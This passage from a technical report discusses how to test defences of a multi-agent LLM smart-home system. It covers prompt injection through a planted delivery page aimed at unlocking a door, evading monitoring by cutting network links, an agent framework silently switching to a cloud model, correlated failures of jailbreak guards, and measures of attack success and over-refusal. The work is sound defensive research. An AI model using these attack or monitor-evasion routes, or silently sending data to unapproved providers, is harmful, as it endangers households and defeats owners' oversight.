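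The main objection is that an attacker could cut the connection to escape monitoring and then misuse whatever still works. This is especially serious for emergency actions. If a rule unlocks every door in a fire, for example, a burglar could get in by fooling a temperature sensor, so the rule shouldn't depend on an agent's conclusion that there is a fire. A door that always opens from the inside with an ordinary handle lets people escape without being unlocked from the outside. Other emergency rules can use dedicated equipment, such as a wired smoke detector, and the agents shouldn't be able to change those rules.

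### The gap during a network switch

The phone in Zhan and colleagues' house was unreachable for 35.7 seconds, and restoring the network took 33.6 of those seconds. In 50 separate trials that blocked only the connection to the broker, reconnecting took 9.3 milliseconds on average, regardless of how long the block had lasted. A faster broker would therefore barely shorten the outage.

The backup path, a USB link for developers, was unusual because it worked only while a cable connected the phone to a computer. The researchers didn't test a switch to a mobile network, the backup most people's phones would use. They also didn't report repeated trials of the full switch, so its normal variation is unknown.

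If the phone agent acts just before it loses the connection, the record of its action may arrive more than 35 seconds late, and an attacker who can disrupt the WiFi can choose when this happens.

A phone may also be able to act during the gap. Zhan and colleagues later added a second phone agent, Darcy, that controls some devices by operating the manufacturers' apps on its screen. If such a phone could not reach the broker but still had mobile data, it could keep using those apps, and the broker would have no record of the commands. The lock should therefore accept commands only through its enforcement point, and the owner should remove any manufacturer's app that can bypass it.

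Keeping WiFi and mobile data active together would shorten the gap, though it uses more battery. The counter in each signed message can reveal what is missing. If the gateway receives message 4185 straight after 4181, it can detect that three messages haven't arrived. It can then refuse to unlock anything for that phone until the missing records arrive or the owner approves the request.

### Switching to a cloud model without notice

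Systems also switch between models. When the phone agent in the house received more sensor data than its local model could handle, the framework switched to a cloud provider without notifying anyone. The researchers saw no lookups of Anthropic's address before the test and ten during it, and the number of packets to and from the phone rose from 190 to 434.

This is good evidence that a switch can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence about how much data went to the provider, because Zhan and colleagues don't report the number of bytes sent. They also list a cloud model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the phone agent, so the test may have used a different configuration from the one in daily use.

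An attacker could trigger the switch by sending the agent too much data. The agent's data would then go to the model provider, and normally not to the attacker, but this could still break a promise such as keeping a patient's readings inside a hospital. The fallback has a legitimate purpose, since the agent would have failed to answer without it. The problem is that nobody authorised it or knew about it.

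Zhan and colleagues suggest either blocking the fallback for sensitive information or recording it in the audit log. Blocking is safer for private data, because the owner can learn about the fallback from the log only after the data has been sent. When the fallback is blocked, the agent can process the data in smaller pieces or report that it can't finish the task.

A better way to enforce this is to send all model requests through one local program that checks the provenance label on the data, the agent's permissions and the chosen provider. The program treats a change of model like any other request and refuses it unless a rule allows it. A setting in the agent framework isn't enough, since a faulty update or a malicious add-on could change it. A firewall can block connections to unapproved providers, but the agents in this house need cloud models for ordinary work, and a firewall can't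 distinguish a question about the weather from a week of motion-sensor readings sent to the same provider.

There is little evidence about when a system should use a cloud model. In the systems that Moghaddam and colleagues surveyed, the decision depends on signals such as the difficulty of the task, the local model's confidence or the sensitivity of the data. No study compared its signal with another's. One system removes identifying health information on the device before it queries a cloud model for advice. This reduces exposure but only works if the device detects everything that could identify the patient.

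### What "zero egress" measured

Zhan and colleagues recorded the gateway's network traffic for ten minutes and found that it sent no data to outside addresses. This supports only the claim that the gateway can read sensors, publish messages and switch lights without contacting the internet.

If the gateway agent had consulted its cloud model during those ten minutes, the recording should have included traffic to the provider. It included none, which suggests that the test ran the commands without asking the model what to do. The test therefore doesn't show that the agents worked without the internet.

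The recording also covered only one of the three machines, so it would have missed any calls from the orchestrating agent to its cloud model. The system also sends copies of the agents' messages to Telegram, which can include the same commands and status reports that the local broker was supposed to keep inside the building. The researchers' network diagram shows both the cloud calls and the Telegram messages leaving the building.

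Because the workloads differ, Zhan and colleagues also compare single operations. A local command used about 805 bytes, all inside the private network, while a cloud call sent about 3,244 bytes over the internet. This four-to-one ratio is a weak measure of privacy, which depends on where the data goes and what it contains.

The local figure leaves out cloud traffic. The ten cloud calls in the study sent about 6.5 KB each, so if each of the 30 light commands had needed one such call, about 195 KB would have left the house in ten minutes. The true amount could be much higher or lower, depending on how often the agents call their models and how much of the conversation they send each time.

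## Testing the whole system

Zhan and colleagues' ten-minute recording of a house's network traffic was weak evidence for the broad claim that the agents kept the household's data at home. A test of the combined defences can also provide only weak evidence for a broad claim unless the designer first writes down what the system should withstand.

### A claim that a test can disprove

"The house is secure against prompt injection" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the attacker, the protected property, the components that must stay honest and the expected recovery. For the front door, it could be:

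- Attacker: someone who controls any web page that the phone agent reads, knows how the defences work, and can cut the internet connection or the WiFi for up to an hour.
- Protected property: the door unlocks only when the owner has approved that opening.
- Components that must stay honest: the lock's enforcement point, the owner's approval app and the hardware that stores her key.
- Recovery: within ten minutes of reconnecting, every revoked credential has stopped working and no agent acts on anything the page planted.

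The Mac mini isn't on the list of honest components, so the claim has to hold even when the tester controls that machine. The claim can hold in that case only if the enforcement point checks the owner's signature itself. A designer who doesn't want to run that test should add the Mac mini to the list, which makes the claim weaker but more accurate.

The claim also needs to state a maximum success rate, because no test can show that an attack never succeeds. If 300 independent runs produce no unlock, the tester can be 95% confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no unlock. Neither result rules out a more effective attack that the tester didn't try.

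### A test plan for the house

The tester should use a lock on a workbench, with invented door codes and calendar entries. Each run repeats the delivery-page attack, which succeeds if the bolt moves without the owner's approval. A sensor on the bolt can record any movement, so the tester doesn't have to rely on what an agent reports.

| Configuration | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
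|---|---|---|
| One agent alone, with both a browser and the lock | The three agents | Whether dividing the work makes the attack easier or harder |
| The full system with all defences on | The full system with all defences off | How much protection the defences give together |
| The full system without one link, such as the shared calendar | The full system | Whether the attack depends on that link |
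| The full system with one defence off | The full system with all defences on | What the remaining defences fail to stop |
| An attacker who knows the defences | An attacker with a fixed list of texts | How much of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance |
| A network failure during the attack | The same attack on a working network | Whether the protected property and the recovery survive an outage |

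If the house's defences already block every attack, removing the calendar can't lower the attack success rate further, so the tester should also run the single-agent and missing-link comparisons with the defences off. The single-agent comparison should cover each agent's model.

Switching off one defence at a time can make a useful defence look worthless. The policy engine would block the delivery-page attack even without the input filter, so removing the filter leaves the attack's success rate at zero. Testing each defence alone as well would show what the filter contributes. For six defences, that makes 14 configurations (all on, all off, six with one missing and six with only one), compared with 64 for every combination.

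*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* reports a whole-system experiment in which a misled agent could still request signatures when hardware key storage was the only control.

The tester should also record where each attack stopped. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts attacks by four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts the attack but stops by itself, the model carries out the attack but something outside the model blocks the result, or the attack succeeds. To distinguish them, Han records the traffic between each agent and its model at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker controls.

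A low attack success rate may be weak evidence that some of the defences work. If the model refuses in 98 of 100 runs, the enforcement point has been tested on at most two forbidden commands. The tester should therefore also send forbidden commands straight to the enforcement point, as if the model had already been fooled.

To simulate an attacker who knows the defences, testers should set a fixed budget of attempts and, as with compressed models, run a new search against each configuration. They also need to use more than one kind of search. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model that cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack, which used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, had a 19% success rate with about a thirtieth of the budget.

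A network failure does the most damage at particular moments, so the tester should cut the connection on purpose at each of them:

- after the owner reports her phone stolen, but before the enforcement point learns of it
- while the orchestrating agent is waiting for the policy engine's decision
- just after the bolt moves, but before the gateway sends its log

The tester should cut the internet and the home network separately, because each cut disables different parts of the system. An outage of about 35 seconds would match the one in the example house, and an hour would test the limit in the claim. During each outage, the door should stay locked against the attacker, the owner should still be able to get in, and no agent should switch to an unapproved cloud model. Afterwards, the log should be complete and commands from a stolen phone should fail.

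### Do the defences fail together?

Security guidance often recommends adding layers of defense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers". Controls at different layers aren't necessarily independent, though, and dependent controls can provide much less protection than independent ones.

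Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% together. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, they miss 10% together, and the second defence adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two defences that examine the same input:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *P* is the share of attacks that both miss, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, this becomes *P* = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the combined miss rate to 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent failures. If the defences tend to miss different attacks, *ρ* is negative and the combined rate is below 1%.

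Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on agents' tool calls. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The results cover 560 actions that the checks should have blocked:

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
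| Text patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two language models are worth about 1.3 layers, and the patterns with one language model about 2.1. A designer who already has one model as a judge would therefore probably gain more from fixed rules than from another judge.

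This supports putting ordinary code in front of the lock, but it doesn't prove that rules and models fail independently. Chenglin Yang formally tested for independence, but the data were too uncertain to pass. The attackers also didn't adapt to the checks, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The patterns were much weaker on unfamiliar material, missing 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection that dealt mainly with cloud systems, compared with about 6% in the two collections connected with their development. At a miss rate like 52.9%, even a perfectly independent check lets through about half of what the other check misses.

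Improving one defence may not improve the whole system. Adding patterns for cloud systems reduced the pattern checker's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But any set of three judges would already have stopped every additional action the new patterns caught.

The results also depend on how the tester counts escalations, the requests that a check sends to a person. One judge in the study missed 1.4% of harmful actions when escalated actions counted as caught, and 9.8% when they didn't. For the front door, an escalation succeeds only if the owner answers correctly, so a test should include an owner who is asleep and one who approves without reading.

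Cloud models can also change during a test. In 50 of 112 batches sent to one judge, the provider answered with a different version from the one requested, and usually the only sign was the model name recorded with each reply. The agents in the house use cloud models too, so the tester should save the model name from every reply.

Even after measuring pairs of defences, testers still need to attack the assembled system. One defence may rewrite a prompt before the next one reads it, and an attacker has to find text that gets past all of them in sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven jailbreak defences around a 7-billion-parameter model. In every comparison that was precise enough, more attacks succeeded against the assembled defences than their separate results predicted.

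They also found that correlation between attack successes against different defences is hard to interpret. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defences clearly exceeded that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others. A tester should therefore repeat the attack without any defence, as a baseline, before concluding that two defences share a weakness.

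### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose an attacker sends ten hostile messages in each of 100 runs. One message succeeds in each of 30 runs, and none succeed in the other 70. The attack success rate is 3% if the tester counts messages (30 of 1,000) and 30% if the tester counts runs (30 of 100). A product with a 3% rate per message may be no safer than one with a 30% rate per run.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, but with different units and definitions of success. They recommend using more specific names, such as "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate, and stating what counted as success.

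Differences in the number of attempts cause similar confusion. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one jailbreak method was better than another because it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31%. The method with the higher score had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the other had a single try. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

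The researchers also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

Mistakes by whoever judges the outcomes can distort the rate as well. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the expected result is

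measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate. Suppose attacks really succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures. The test will report about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same judge for two systems doesn't solve this, because its error rates may differ between them. The bolt sensor avoids most of the problem for the door. For attacks that aim to reveal private information, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions on each system.

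Two rates are comparable only if the tests use the same type of attack, definition of success, unit and number of attempts, and treat incomplete runs the same way. For example, leaving out runs in which the phone agent never opened the delivery page would raise the success rate without any change in the system.

### What the protection costs

The tester should also run ordinary tasks in the same configurations, such as letting in an expected courier, switching on a light and answering a question about a parcel, because a system that never opens the door would pass every attack test. The results should include the share of tasks the system completed, the legitimate requests it refused and the number of times it asked the owner for approval.

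False refusals add up as the designer adds checks. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests, together they block 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they make the same errors. Independent errors therefore help against attacks but make the system more annoying to use. Based on the separate results for Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven defences, the expected refusal rate for harmless requests was 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%.

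The delay that the controls add to an unlock request can be estimated roughly from separate measurements:

| Part of the request | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Command, from publication to confirmation | 117 |
| Four signatures from hardware key storage, at 46 ms each | 184 |
| One more message through the broker | 64 |
| Policy decision | 10 |
| Total | 375 |

This leaves out the owner's fingerprint check and the models. At the speed of the development board mentioned earlier, three agents that each called a local model once could need about six seconds. The models would then cause far more delay than the security checks, unless one of those checks also used a language model. These figures come from different machines, so the tester still has to time the whole request. The tester also has to measure the 95th percentile of that total time directly, because the 95th percentiles of the parts don't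 generally add up to it.

The extra energy for a task is

*E* = (*W* − *W*₀) × *t*,

where *W* is the power in watts during the task, *W*₀ the power when idle and *t* the time in seconds. A check that raises the gateway's power by 6 watts for 2 seconds uses 12 joules. A monitor that adds only 1 watt but runs all day uses 86,400 joules, as much as 7,200 of those checks. A designer who measured energy only while the door was opening would miss nearly all of the monitor's cost. A power meter at the socket is enough for the gateway and the Mac mini, while for the phone the tester can measure how much faster the battery drains.

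Moghaddam and colleagues provide a checklist that would make such results easier to compare. It includes median and 95th-percentile delay, task success, energy use in joules, megabytes transferred, cost per task and the share of failures the system recovered from. The tester should also report the network conditions, such as a round-trip time between 10 and 200 milliseconds or an intermittent connection.

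Testers should weigh a defence's benefits against its drawbacks separately for each action. A defence that reduces successful attacks from 4% to 1% of runs but turns away one courier in ten may be worth having for the front door, but for the hall light it would be a nuisance with little benefit.

### What researchers have tested so far

Most of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack the comparisons that the test plan calls for. Only 6 of the 21 that needed a single-agent comparison made one. Thirty-six evaluations, including some of those 21, studied effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of the 36 tested the relationship between the agents. Sixteen of the 44 tested a defence as well as an attack.

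Of the 44 evaluations, 42 used a fixed set of agents. The other two let a limited number of new agents join under one administrator. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a guest's agent joins the house, when an agent creates a helper, or when the owner removes an agent that still has valid tokens. The test plan should include all three cases.

In the October 2026 mapping by Moghaddam and colleagues, 29 of the 45 studies used physical hardware. Only six released code or data, which makes the results difficult to check. Forty-two compared their system with at least one alternative, but only 15 switched off parts of their own system to find out what each part contributed. Few tested their systems against an attacker. Moghaddam and colleagues outline a shared benchmark that would vary tasks, networks, stored information and security settings, but they haven't built it.

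There appears to be no 2026 benchmark or field trial that attacks several layers of an edge agent system together and measures the combined result on edge devices. Several studies come close:

- Zhan and colleagues used real household devices, but they left out attacks on the models and didn't test a set of defences.
- *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes six experiments, which include prompt injection, hardware key storage and delay. All its model calls went through a cloud provider.
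- *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) used ten Raspberry Pi 4 computers as gateways. Each replayed recorded attacks and made 100 security decisions, for a total of 1,000. The researchers logged the delay and estimated energy use with a power model. The language models ran in the cloud and helped choose defences for other devices, so the agents themselves weren't the target.
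- *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (2026) used five Raspberry Pis with sensors and encrypted MQTT connections. The researchers created the attack data by altering synthetic records of normal traffic, so nobody attacked the running system.
- Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, wrote 50 failure cases for Home Assistant with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. The cases include cloud outages and divided networks, and the test environment combined real and simulated devices. They test recovery from faults, not attacks. The researchers also tried to run their open models locally but ran out of memory, so they used a hosting service instead.

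Zhan and colleagues' installation would be a good starting point for a combined test, because it already has the devices, the broker and measurements of the undefended system. Researchers would need to add the planted delivery page, a lock on a workbench and the defences, then repeat the runs with the internet connection cut. They should also run at least one agent on a local model. Otherwise, cutting the connection would stop all three agents, and the door would stay locked whether or not the defences worked.
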